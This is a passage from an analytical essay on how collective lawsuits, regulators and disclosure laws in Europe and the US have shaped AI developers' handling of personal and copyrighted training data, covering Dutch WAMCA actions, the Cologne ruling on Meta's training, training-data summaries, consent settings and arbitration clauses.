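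Companies that settle may have behaved worse than most developers, because a company that expects embarrassing evidence at trial has more reason to settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that cases that reach a verdict tend to be close ones, because both sides settle the cases whose outcomes they can predict. Neither settled cases nor tried cases are therefore a fair sample of all disputes.

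The most publicized settlements may also be atypical. *Bartz* and the Facebook settlement are among the largest of their kind, and a company that pays $1.5 billion draws far more attention to its records than one that pays $2 million over a time clock. Smaller settlements are much more common, and their conduct terms might be better or worse.

Most settlements with individuals are missing from the public record because they need no judge's approval and usually include a promise of secrecy. A single narrator who complains might get her recordings deleted more easily than a class of millions could, since the developer would have to find only her files. If her settlement is confidential, other narrators won't learn from it that they could ask for the same.

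## Collective actions by associations in Europe

Anthropic and Facebook settled after judges had certified classes against them, so both companies could expect a trial and estimate what it might cost. European associations have claimed billions of euros over personal data, but few of their cases have come close to a ruling on the company's conduct. The Netherlands is the best place to study why, because since 2020 its law has let associations claim damages for any kind of harm on behalf of everyone in a group who doesn't opt out.

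### What happened to 95 Dutch cases

Before 2020, a Dutch association could ask a court only for an order, or for a declaration that a company had broken the law. The Act on the Collective Redress of Mass Damages, which lawyers call WAMCA after its Dutch initials, added claims for money. It also set out a fixed series of stages:

1. The association enters its summons in a public register, and other associations get at least three months to bring competing claims.
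2. The court decides whether the case is admissible. It checks the association's governance, funding and support, and whether the group's claims are similar enough to hear together.
3. The court appoints one association to lead, defines the group and lets Dutch residents opt out.
4. The two sides must try to settle.
5. The court considers whether the company broke the law and what it owes.

*Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, covers all 95 actions that associations had brought under the WAMCA by 30 April 2025. No court had awarded collective damages in any of them. Every action for damages was still at first instance or on appeal, apart from at least two that settled before the court had ruled on admissibility. *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, reports that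 courts of first instance took an average of 554 days to decide admissibility. The developer in the podcast example released its second model seven months after its first. At that pace, it could release two more before a Dutch court decided whether an action over the recordings could proceed.

Associations can skip most of the second-stage checks if they have a non-commercial aim, have very little money at stake and don't claim damages. By April 2025, courts had admitted 25 of these public-interest actions and only 10 ordinary ones, although associations had brought about as many of each. An association that wanted a judge to make a developer log its sources or act on deletion requests could probably use this route, unless the judge regarded the case as a "prelude to compensation". Rijnhout and colleagues report that it is unclear exactly what that phrase covers.

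Delay is expensive for whoever pays the association's lawyers. Suppose a funder puts €5 million into a case and wants a return of 20% a year. After 554 days it needs €6.6 million back, and after six years it needs €14.9 million. Small cases are therefore hard to finance, which encourages associations to claim for as many people as possible. Yet the lawyers, judges and others surveyed by Rijnhout and colleagues said that very broad or very large claims are hard to settle. They also said that long uncertainty over admissibility removes the incentive to settle, since a company has little reason to pay an association that may have no right to sue.

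### Sixteen privacy cases and €80 billion

BEUC also summarises a 2026 article, *€80 Billion in claims, but no damage?*, on the 16 collective actions that associations brought in the Netherlands under the GDPR between 2020 and July 2026. The associations claim an estimated €80 billion or more in total. That averages €5 billion a case, or over €4,000 for each of the country's roughly 18 million inhabitants, many of whom belong to several of the groups represented.

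According to the summary, the main difficulty is proving damage for a whole group when the claims rest on loss of control, invasion of privacy or fear of future misuse. An association can prove a breach of the GDPR from the company's conduct, but the Court of Justice also requires proof of damage, which depends on the people affected, and most of them have never heard of the case. In the TikTok case, the Amsterdam appeal court thought that grouping users into categories could solve this, while the Berlin court in the X case thought it could not.

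Claims for the economic value of the data do not depend on people's feelings, and they may have become slightly easier to argue. In November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that Facebook could not call itself free if users paid with their data. *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises her reasoning that personal data can be a form of payment because, with consent to its commercial use, it has economic value for the platform. The judges may disagree with her, and the case is about advertising rules rather than damages. It is also another example of delay, since a federation of German consumer groups brought it over a sentence on Facebook's registration page in February 2015.

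### How much support does an association need?

The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce in 2020. It accuses them of using cookies to build advertising profiles of ten million Dutch internet users and wants €5 billion from each company, or at least €500 a user. Six years later, the courts have not decided whether the foundation may bring the case.

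An association has to be sufficiently representative of the people it sues for. The Amsterdam District Court found that the foundation was not. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because visitors to the foundation's website had clicked a "like" button and other organisations supported it. On 17 July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal judges had applied too low a standard, as Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains. They had asked only whether a "not insignificant" number of people backed the case, when they should have asked whether a sufficiently large proportion of the group did, because the judgment will bind everyone who does not opt out. Anonymous likes can't show this unless somebody can connect them to members of the group.

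The Supreme Court did not specify a percentage or require membership or registration. If an association's supporters are a balanced reflection of the whole group, a judge can infer that the wider group supports the case. Backing from other organisations also counts. The appeal court in The Hague must now decide the point again, based on the facts at the time of its ruling.

This requirement favours developers that say nothing about their training data. When a platform emails its users about its plans for AI, an association can recruit supporters from those who are annoyed, but podcast guests whose voices a crawler copied don't know that there is anything to sign. An association could still try to recruit a small but balanced set of supporters, such as podcast guests of different ages and professions. It would first need to know roughly who is in the training set, and usually only the developer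 knows that.

Funding is another obstacle at this stage. SOMI, the foundation behind the TikTok case, is one of nine Dutch bodies that the EU recognises as qualified entities, which means courts elsewhere in the EU must presume that it may sue. Five of the nine were set up specifically to protect privacy. In May 2026, in SOMI's Dutch case against X, the Amsterdam District Court nevertheless doubted that the foundation was protecting its supporters' interests well enough, because one funding arrangement covered both that case and SOMI's other cases across the EU. The court asked how much money SOMI had and how far SOMI, rather than its funders, controlled the litigation. According to BEUC, a Portuguese court has asked the Court of Justice whether an association is independent if a funder finances the case and pays the association's board members.

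### Does each person have to agree?

A case against Amazon could decide whether any of the Dutch GDPR claims for damages can go ahead in their current form. Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland, a data protection foundation, sued the company in Rotterdam, and in 2025 the court referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The case, C-523/25, was still pending in August 2026.

The dispute is about Article 80 of the GDPR. Its first paragraph lets a non-profit body claim compensation for a person who has given it a mandate, where national law permits. Its second paragraph allows countries to let such bodies act without a mandate, but it lists only complaints and court remedies, not compensation. The preamble adds that these bodies may not be allowed to claim compensation without a mandate. Read literally, these provisions rule out opt-out actions for damages under the GDPR.

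Supporters of the Dutch system reply that people do get a choice, but later. In *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the Rotterdam judges asked whether it matters that a person can opt out in writing at two points, after the court appoints the lead association and again after any settlement. Supporters can also point to the Representative Actions Directive, which covers GDPR breaches and lets consumers express their wish to take part tacitly.

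If the Court requires mandates, the Dutch system will work much like an opt-in system. In the example of a million app users with €100 claims, the total would fall from €99.4 million to about €2 million if 2% of them signed mandates.

The answers to two of the Rotterdam court's other questions could help associations. The first is whether the Netherlands may impose its own requirements, such as representativeness, on bodies that already satisfy the GDPR. If it may not, The Privacy Collective's problem with the likes would largely disappear, though it might then need mandates from ten million people. The second is whether a body must have a track record in data protection, which would affect foundations set up for a single case.

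None of this prevents associations from seeking court orders. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that national law may let a consumer association seek an order over GDPR breaches without a mandate from the people affected, and associations have used such actions to try to stop AI training.

### The attempt to stop Meta's training

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU on Facebook and Instagram, and on users' interactions with its AI assistant. Users could object through a form, but Meta did not ask for their consent. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to prevent the training, which was due to start on 27 May.

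The judges refused on 23 May. Consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows a company to use personal data. Another is a legitimate interest that people's own rights do not override, and the court accepted, after a preliminary review, that Meta had one. It gave these reasons:

- Training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and Meta had no equally effective method that would intrude less.
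- The posts were already public. Users knew of the plan and could object or make their posts private, and Meta said that the data would not include identifiers such as names and email addresses.
- Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, for example about health or religion. But a user who puts such facts about herself in a public post must know that anyone can read them, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports.
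- The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services without consent. The judges took this to mean linking data about the same user, which Meta was not doing, according to Wojtas and Mecklenburg, in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*.

They were less sure about sensitive facts that users post about other people. They assumed that the ban on using such data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. A woman whose cousin has posted about her illness would have to find the post, work out that Meta might train on it and complain.

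The association could not appeal against the decision in these urgent proceedings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the decision offers important guidance for any company that wants to train AI on customers' data, and Freshfields calls the reasoning convincing. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) harshly criticises the decision. Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. According to them, the judges said on 22 May that Meta's plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, but ruled the opposite a day later.

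In her account, the evidence is more worrying than the change of mind, which judges are entitled to. Urgent proceedings in Germany rely largely on formal written affirmations, which it is a crime to falsify. According to her sources, the statements the court had from Meta's product director in California were informal and did not meet the legal requirements. The court also gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish data protection authority, Meta's main regulator in the EU, had published the night before. Because training had not begun, there was no finished dataset to inspect, and Meta won without showing a record that an outsider could test. The judges had to rely on Meta's description of what it would do.

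Meta's public documents don't establish what data it uses either. The privacy policy that took effect on 27 May lists information from partners among the data for developing AI. In a later case, Meta told a German court that it did not train Llama, its family of language models, on partners' data, because the data was useless for that purpose. The court accepted that the policy only listed what Meta *might* process. A policy this broad protects Meta if it later decides to use more data, but users can learn little from it about what happened to theirs.

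SOMI brought that later case, applying to a court in Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025, a month after the training had started. The judges dismissed the application on 12 August, finding that it was not urgent because SOMI had known of the plan since the announcement in April. Pesch objects that suing over a plan is different from suing over an ongoing practice, and that the announcement was too vague to act on. If other courts follow the ruling, an association that wants an urgent order will have a few weeks after an announcement to hire lawyers and file.

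Meta was also unusually open about its training plans. Pesch acknowledges that its announcement and objection form gave users more control than its rivals did. X users learned mostly from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets, and LinkedIn reportedly began training before it had updated its privacy policy. Neither company faced an urgent case before training began, because the public did not know about its plans.

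### noyb's letter

On 14 May 2025 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. As a qualified entity, noyb can seek an injunction in several EU countries. It argued that an injunction would require Meta to stop the data processing and delete any AI system it had trained illegally. According to noyb, Meta would have to delete the whole model if it had mixed European data with other data.

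The last step follows because a company that recorded where each post came from can remove the European posts from its dataset, but not their influence from the model's weights. Meta would have to either retrain without them or go back to a copy of the model it had saved before adding them. A developer that took the threat seriously would therefore have a reason to keep such a copy and to log when European data went in. The threat is weaker for models that Meta has published, because thousands of people have already downloaded them and a court can't make Meta retrieve those copies.

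No court has yet ordered Meta to delete a model over this training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 that a regulator could order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model. The Cologne judges did not address whether a civil court would order deletion at an association's request.

noyb also estimated the damages. If each of roughly 400 million European users received €500, Meta would owe €200 billion, more than three times its 2024 profit. The figure shrinks quickly under the rules that courts have actually applied. At the €100 that Germany's Federal Court suggested for a loss of control, it is €40 billion. If only 2% of users join, as they might where people must sign up, it is €800 million, and Meta would owe that only if it lost. Posts that users had published themselves might well be worth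 less than €100.

The letter proposed that Meta ask users for consent, arguing that 10% of them, about 40 million people, would be enough for its AI to learn European languages. Nobody has shown that 10% would agree, or that their posts would represent smaller languages well.

In mid-November 2026, eighteen months after the letter, noyb's public list of its collective cases still described the Meta injunction as "Planned", with no court, filing date or explanation for the delay. The Cologne ruling may have discouraged noyb from filing, since another defeat would help every developer that relies on legitimate interest. Noyb may also have been short of money and staff. In June 2026 it filed for an injunction against CRIF, a credit agency that, according to noyb, scores nearly every adult in Austria mostly by address, age and sex, and it is preparing a claim for about €500 a person. It may also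 have been waiting for the Irish authority. Pesch's sources understood in 2025 that the authority might open proceedings against Meta, though not before October of that year.

### What a threatened case changes

Meta's conduct is the most detailed evidence of how a developer responds to associations, because the company faced several kinds of pressure over the same plan.

| Date | Pressure on Meta | What Meta did |
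|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries | Said within days that it would use only public content, and none from minors |
| June 2024 | The Irish authority asked it to wait | Postponed the training for about a year |
| 2024 to 2025 | Regulators reviewed the plan | Improved the objection form and added de-identification |
| May 2025 | German association applied for an urgent order | Kept to 27 May |
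| May 2025 | noyb threatened an injunction and €200 billion in damages | Kept to 27 May |
| 22 May 2025 | Cologne judges suggested a delay of two or three months, or starting with one platform's data | Refused, and said that using one platform was impossible |
| June 2025 | SOMI applied for an urgent order | Continued training |

Meta made nearly all its changes while regulators were considering the plan, and it made no visible concession to the associations' lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the lawsuits were useless, because the regulators had mostly finished by the time the lawsuits began. The €200 billion letter might have had more influence if the Irish authority had stayed silent in May 2025. Associations also had a part in the earlier changes, since noyb's complaints came shortly before the Irish request. Meta's lawyers may also have advised stronger safeguards because they expected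 someone to sue, in which case the effect would appear in the table as a response to regulators.

The changes mostly concerned which data Meta would use and how people could refuse, and none gave outsiders a way to check the dataset. Pesch notes that by September 2025 the objection form warned that Meta could still train on information about an objector in other people's public posts. Meta's answer in Cologne about using one platform's data is also hard to interpret. It could mean that Meta's systems could not separate the sources, which would suggest poor records, or only that half the data would not have been enough.

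A pending claim for damages may have even less effect. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a lawsuit only once it thinks a loss is probable and can estimate it, and a Dutch case that has not passed the admissibility stage would rarely qualify. The case may therefore not appear in managers' budgets at all. But a company with a pending case has lawyers reading its internal documents as the association would, and, as American companies found after data breaches, this can lead to more careful wording rather than better records.

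An association without money is an even weaker threat, and the company can often tell when an association lacks funds. Dutch foundations have to meet transparency requirements on their finances, and judges question them about their funders in open court. In the model of the developer's choice, a developer that knows its likely opponent can't pay for a case will estimate q, the probability of a case, as close to zero. Rijnhout and colleagues did not study the law's wider effects on society, so their official evaluation can't show whether the law changed how Dutch companies handle data.

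### Too many lawsuits or too few?

Critics and supporters of these cases both cite the Dutch experience. Leiser's *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation* makes the critics' case. It was written for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton that more than 85 companies help to fund. Leiser accepts that collective redress is essential but objects to the incentives. He argues that claims gather in countries that combine opt-out rules, outside funding and generous treatment of non-material harm. The same few organisations can move from a regulator to a court to a collective action, so a company that wins once may have to defend the same practice again. AI tools also make complaints easier to write. Complaints to the Hamburg data protection authority rose from 2,607 in 2024 to 4,220 in 2025, and the authority cited public use of these tools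 as one reason. Leiser wants clearer rules on what counts as damage, more openness about funding, admissibility tests tied to demonstrable harm, and coordination between regulators and courts.

*Collective Action in the Netherlands*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimates that 31 Dutch companies that spend heavily on research could lose €5.5 billion in market value if mass litigation grew quickly.

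There are too few Dutch cases to suggest a claims industry. The 95 actions averaged about 18 a year, fewer than under the old law. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, the evaluation shows that the Netherlands has avoided an American claims culture. The 16 GDPR actions amount to two or three a year. The high-growth scenario behind the €5.5 billion figure has not occurred so far, although Houthoff, which represents companies, reports a dramatic rise in privacy cases in recent years.

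Other parts of Leiser's argument hold up better. The same names do recur. The Privacy Collective followed its case against Oracle and Salesforce with one against the advertising company AppLovin in May 2026, and SOMI has sued TikTok, X, Meta and Snapchat. SOMI also went to Schleswig-Holstein with the same law firm that had just lost in Cologne, which is close to the repeated litigation he describes, though the second court disposed of it in less than seven weeks. And €80 billion is hard to connect to any harm that a court has found. But Dutch judges already apply much of the filter that he wants. He himself cites an Amsterdam ruling that turned away a foundation suing X over tracking in tens of thousands of apps, because it had shown neither real support nor enough in common between the claims. (His footnote for it describes a criminal fraud conviction, so the ruling is hard to look up.)

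Consumer groups and some scholars think the admissibility filter is the problem. BEUC accepts it as a check on unfounded cases but wants it short. It criticises the Dutch 554 days and the delay in a Slovenian case, which a court dismissed at the approval stage after almost four years. It contrasts these with Latvia, where a judge has ten days to decide whether to accept a claim. *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* (2025) argues for collective compensation of data harms, and a shorter post on Transformative Private Law holds that the GDPR is flexible enough to allow it in full. On this view, a violation built into a company's business model may cause harms that courts should recognise in their own right. In a 2026 paper that BEUC summarises, Alexander Morell and Daniel Schellenberg argue that outside funders are indispensable, because scattered victims can't organise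 and pay for a case themselves.

The Dutch cases support their complaint about delay, but can't yet test their claim that the GDPR leaves room for full compensation, because no judge has reached the point of calculating a collective award. A shorter admissibility stage would lead to that test sooner, but the outcome might go against them if judges decided, as in Berlin, that each person's harm needs its own hearing. The number of cases doesn't settle the argument about deterrence. Eighteen a year could mean that companies behave well because they fear being sued, or that suing is too slow and costly to deter them.

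Both sides argue mainly about damages, although Dutch courts have been much more willing to admit cases that don't seek them. An association could ask a court to order a developer to record the sources of its training data, and its members would not have to prove distress or sign a mandate. A commercial funder would have no proceeds to share in, so the association would have to pay for the case with donations or public money.

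## What AI developers have changed, and why

Meta altered its European training plan while regulators were reviewing it, and made no visible concessions to the associations that sued. Dating other developers' changes in the same way helps separate the influence of lawsuits from that of laws, regulators and customers. It also matters whether outsiders can check each change. Anyone can see a new opt-out switch on a settings page, but only the developer knows whether the next training run excludes the chats of users who opted out.

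| Date | Change | What came shortly before | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI stops training on data that businesses send through its programming interface, unless they agree | Pressure from business customers | The terms |
| April 2023 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT users turn off training | Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT | That the switch exists |
| August 2024 | X stops using some EU users' posts to train its Grok model | The Irish regulator took X to court | Nothing |
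| November 2024 | X adds AI training to the licence its users give it | No particular event | The terms |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces that it will train on consumers' chats unless they refuse | No particular event | That the switch exists |
| September 2025 | OpenAI lets parents turn off training for a teenager's linked account | A family's lawsuit and a federal inquiry | That the switch exists |
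| November 2025 | Suno promises new music models based on licensed recordings | Record labels' copyright suit | Very little |
| January 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish statements about training data | A California law took effect | The wording |
| July 2026 | Google and OpenAI publish EU summaries for models already on sale | EU fines were about to become possible | The wording |

Only two of these changes closely followed private lawsuits, and neither suit was a collective case over personal data. Suno made its promise when it settled Warner Music's suit over recordings Warner owned. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The controls were mainly for safety, and the training switch was one of several settings. Facebook's deletion of face templates, now five years old, is still a clearer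 example of a change after a collective privacy suit.

The table omits changes that companies did not make public. For example, a developer that dropped a risky dataset on its lawyers' advice would have no reason to announce it.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the questions were harder, with only nine unchanged. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

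Companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquire data, and 15% for describing its size, languages and other properties. A company has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, so even one with full marks would disclose much less than the log in the podcast example contains. Only IBM named the sources it licenses. Only IBM and at most one other company earned the point for giving a third party direct access to the data.

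Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including "a high-level summary" of the datasets (Civil Code section 3111). OpenAI's entire response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is under 300 words. The company writes that it uses "a variety of data sources" and that some of its data "may include personal information". In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Google covers products from its advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini in one similarly brief statement. They find Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but conclude that none is specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data.

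QuillBot, a smaller company that makes writing software, has been somewhat more specific. It says it automatically disguises certain sensitive details in text from the web and users, and that its staff remove personal information from text they label. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects most developers to base their approach on the OpenAI and Anthropic documents. That would resemble Edelman's account of employment law, in which companies copy each other's measures until judges accept them as what the law requires.

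Speed may also have mattered more than care. The blog post *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a detector labelled the disclosure entirely machine-written, and that the disclosure's title still included the word "DRAFT". Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written document can be accurate.

### The European summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to complete a more structured summary, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without any meaningful summary.

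Google and OpenAI published their summaries shortly before they could be fined for not doing so. The first version of Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro models is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, and its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, about seven months after that model's release. This is the best evidence in the table that a particular pressure worked, because the companies had owed the same document for months and published it when fines were near.

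OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on time, the day before the model went on sale. The table compares some of the summary's answers with the invented podcast record given at the start.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra | Podcast record |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text or audio | "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text | 212,000 episodes, each with a hash |
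| Most relevant sites crawled | Kinds of site, including "region-specific portals" | The address of every file from 9,400 feeds |
| Dates | "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026" | 3 to 19 March 2025 |
| Commercial licences | Neither yes nor no, but "broad partnerships" | Signed releases from the hosts of 600 feeds |
| Users' chats | Used, subject to settings and opt-outs | Not applicable |

The Commission asked for domain names in the second row. The dates are also puzzling, because OpenAI did not exist in 2013 and says in its California statement that it began collecting data in about 2018. Both accounts could be true if the European dates include pages that someone else had collected, but a reader can't tell whether they do.

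Other providers are no more specific. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports that no provider named the sites it crawls. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed models from Google, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Anthropic among those missing summaries, although the lab says its view of which models need one is preliminary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes a way to grade the summaries.

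### Why publication can fail to inform

Shen and colleagues explain the weakness of these documents through three gaps between what lawmakers want from disclosure and what they get.

The "specification gap" is the difference between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. A podcast guest who wants to know whether a developer used her voice needs "membership access", a way to look up whether a given item is in the training set. None of the current laws examined requires it. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). A lookup for personal data would need safeguards, because a stranger could otherwise use it to find out whether a particular patient's records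 were in a medical dataset.

Asking AI companies directly has not worked well. Researchers in Los Angeles sent access requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

The "enforcement gap" is that no one makes companies publish or checks what they publish. AB 2013 assigns enforcement to no particular agency. California's attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation under a general law on unfair competition, and private plaintiffs would have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money. A $2,500 penalty is trivial compared with the $5 million that the developer without records expected to pay in the earlier model, unless a court counted a separate violation for every user. Shen and colleagues conclude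 that a developer may rationally break the disclosure law rather than expose itself to copyright or privacy claims.

They compare these laws with American nutrition labels. In 1994 food regulators tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later gave up random testing. Nutrition labels are also far easier to check, since a laboratory can analyse the food, while nobody can work out from a finished model whether its developer obtained consent.

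The "impact gap" is the gap between disclosure and any change in what companies do. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting was less risky for companies. OpenAI's statement that its data "may include personal information" is similar. It is almost certainly true, and would remain so whether the company removed most personal information or none.

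Lobbying helped make the California law vague. Legislators first wanted "a description" of the datasets, but after objections they settled for a high-level summary, with numbers in broad ranges. A stricter law might therefore produce better information if it were enforced.

### Consent settings

OpenAI may train on individual ChatGPT users' chats unless they opt out, according to its September 2026 summary. It excludes business customers' data by default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that customers clearly wanted this. Large customers can refuse to buy, while individual users usually accept the default.

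Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described Anthropic's approach to customer data as "opt-in". In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats. It showed existing users a window with a prominent button to accept the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on, and gave them until 8 October to choose. The company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and otherwise normally for 30 days.

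Anthropic's notice on model training still describes chats that a user has "opted into" sharing. But in its May 2026 privacy policy, copied by ConductAtlas (2026), the company reserves the right to use conversations "even if you opt-out" if it flags them for safety review or users report them. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that a box ticked in advance is not consent under EU law. In Europe, a developer with an opt-out setting like this would probably have to rely on legitimate interest rather than consent, as Meta did in Cologne.

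Anthropic announced the change the same week it settled *Bartz*. Nothing suggests that one caused the other, but chats are legally safer to train on than pirated books or scraped podcasts. Each chat comes from a known account whose owner has clicked to accept the terms, so the developer can at least argue that it has consent. A lawsuit over badly sourced data could therefore lead a company to use more of its own customers' data.

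Google also trained on adults' Gemini chats by default in 2025. It normally deleted chats after 18 months, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. In November 2025, LinkedIn extended training on profiles and public posts to Europe, with the setting on by default. The suit over private messages, withdrawn ten months earlier, evidently had not deterred it.

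Rules for children are stricter, mostly because of statutes. US law has long required a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. In 2025 Google told parents it would not train on the chats of under-13s who used Gemini through supervised accounts. OpenAI's parental switch works only if the parent and teenager link their accounts, so it would not have helped a mother who did not know her daughter was using ChatGPT. Anthropic requires its users to be adults. All these rules depend on the company knowing the user's age.

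### Contracts that prevent group cases

A developer can also reduce its exposure to collective lawsuits by limiting how its users may sue. OpenAI's terms require most American consumers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up class actions, unless they opt out within 30 days. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against such waivers in arbitration agreements.

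A clause that restricts collective claims brings back rational apathy, so a million users with claims of $100 each are little threat to a developer. The developer gets this protection without removing any files, asking anyone for consent or recording where its data came from. In the earlier model, the clause lowers q, the chance of a collective case, and so weakens the developer's reasons both to keep records and to avoid keeping them.

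Companies normally pay most of the fees in arbitration, so lawyers found they could make it expensive by filing thousands of individual demands at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at about $1,900 each, or $9.5 million in total. At that price, demands from 50,000 of the million users could cost the company $95 million in fees, nearly as much as the whole class could claim. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after more than 75,000 people filed demands over recordings made by its Echo speakers. In July 2025 a judge certified a nationwide class of users of Alexa, the assistant in those speakers.

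OpenAI's December 2024 terms limited this tactic by grouping similar claims from the same lawyers into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If a batch cost as much as a single case, the fees for 50,000 claims would total $1.9 million.

These clauses do make companies keep records of user agreement, because a developer has to prove that the user agreed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the arbitration clause of ClassPass, a fitness company, because its sign-up screens did not show clear agreement. A careful company therefore stores what each user saw and when they clicked. These records could also help prove consent to training, but they don't show which models were trained on the user's chats.

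Developers can broaden their legal defence by rewriting their terms of service. X's terms have let it train AI on users' posts since November 2024, and they also include a class action waiver. The FTC warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms to use existing data for AI. In the EU, arbitration clauses and class waivers rarely bind consumers. Such clauses also can't bind people who never accepted any terms, such as podcast guests or people in other users' photographs.

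### Licences, filters and tracing tools

Some developers have begun licensing training data. OpenAI signed a licensing agreement with the Associated Press in July 2023, about two weeks after novelists filed the first authors' copyright suit against it. The negotiations had probably begun before the suit. Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, described the agreement to California legislators as collaboration. Many similar deals followed. A licence from a news agency doesn't mean that the people named in its articles have consented to the use of their data.

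OpenAI also reports filtering out sites that the US government lists as notorious for piracy. It describes them as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", a phrase from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed. *Bartz* may have been a reason too, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. Companies seldom credit a lawsuit for a change, because that would sound like admitting fault, so their own explanations are weak evidence of why they made it.

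IBM has a more obvious commercial reason. It sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it promises to cover some of their legal costs if its models infringe copyright. It also helped develop the data provenance standards of the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. IBM reported that using the standards cut approval time for third-party data by 58%, a benefit that doesn't depend on lawsuits.

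Researchers have done much of the independent work. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academics and volunteers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and made errors in more than half of the licences they did list. The group published a tool for tracing each dataset to its sources, but *Permissive-Washing* still found a similar problem with missing licence documents in 2026.

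In 2024 the same group studied 14,000 websites behind three widely used training collections. Within a year, site owners had blocked AI crawlers from more than 5% of the text in one collection, C4, and from more than 28% of its most important sources. They did this mostly through instructions in a file called robots.txt. A developer that obeys these instructions respects the site owner's wishes, which may differ from those of the people whose posts are on the site.

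Developers still rarely publish their training data. None of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), although a Swiss public consortium has released its model's data and code. Ai2, an American non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes seconds to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in that data. A lookup for individuals is therefore technically possible for text, but it would be harder for a voice, which has no exact words to match.

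### Why a model can't easily forget

Developers train a model in a long series of steps. At each one they measure its errors on a small batch of examples and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the error would change if that weight rose a little. It depends on the batch and the current weights. Suppose a speaker's episode was in the batch at step 1,000. Even if the developer had saved the adjustment made at that step, subtracting it later would not remove the episode's influence, because every later adjustment was calculated using weights the episode had already changed.

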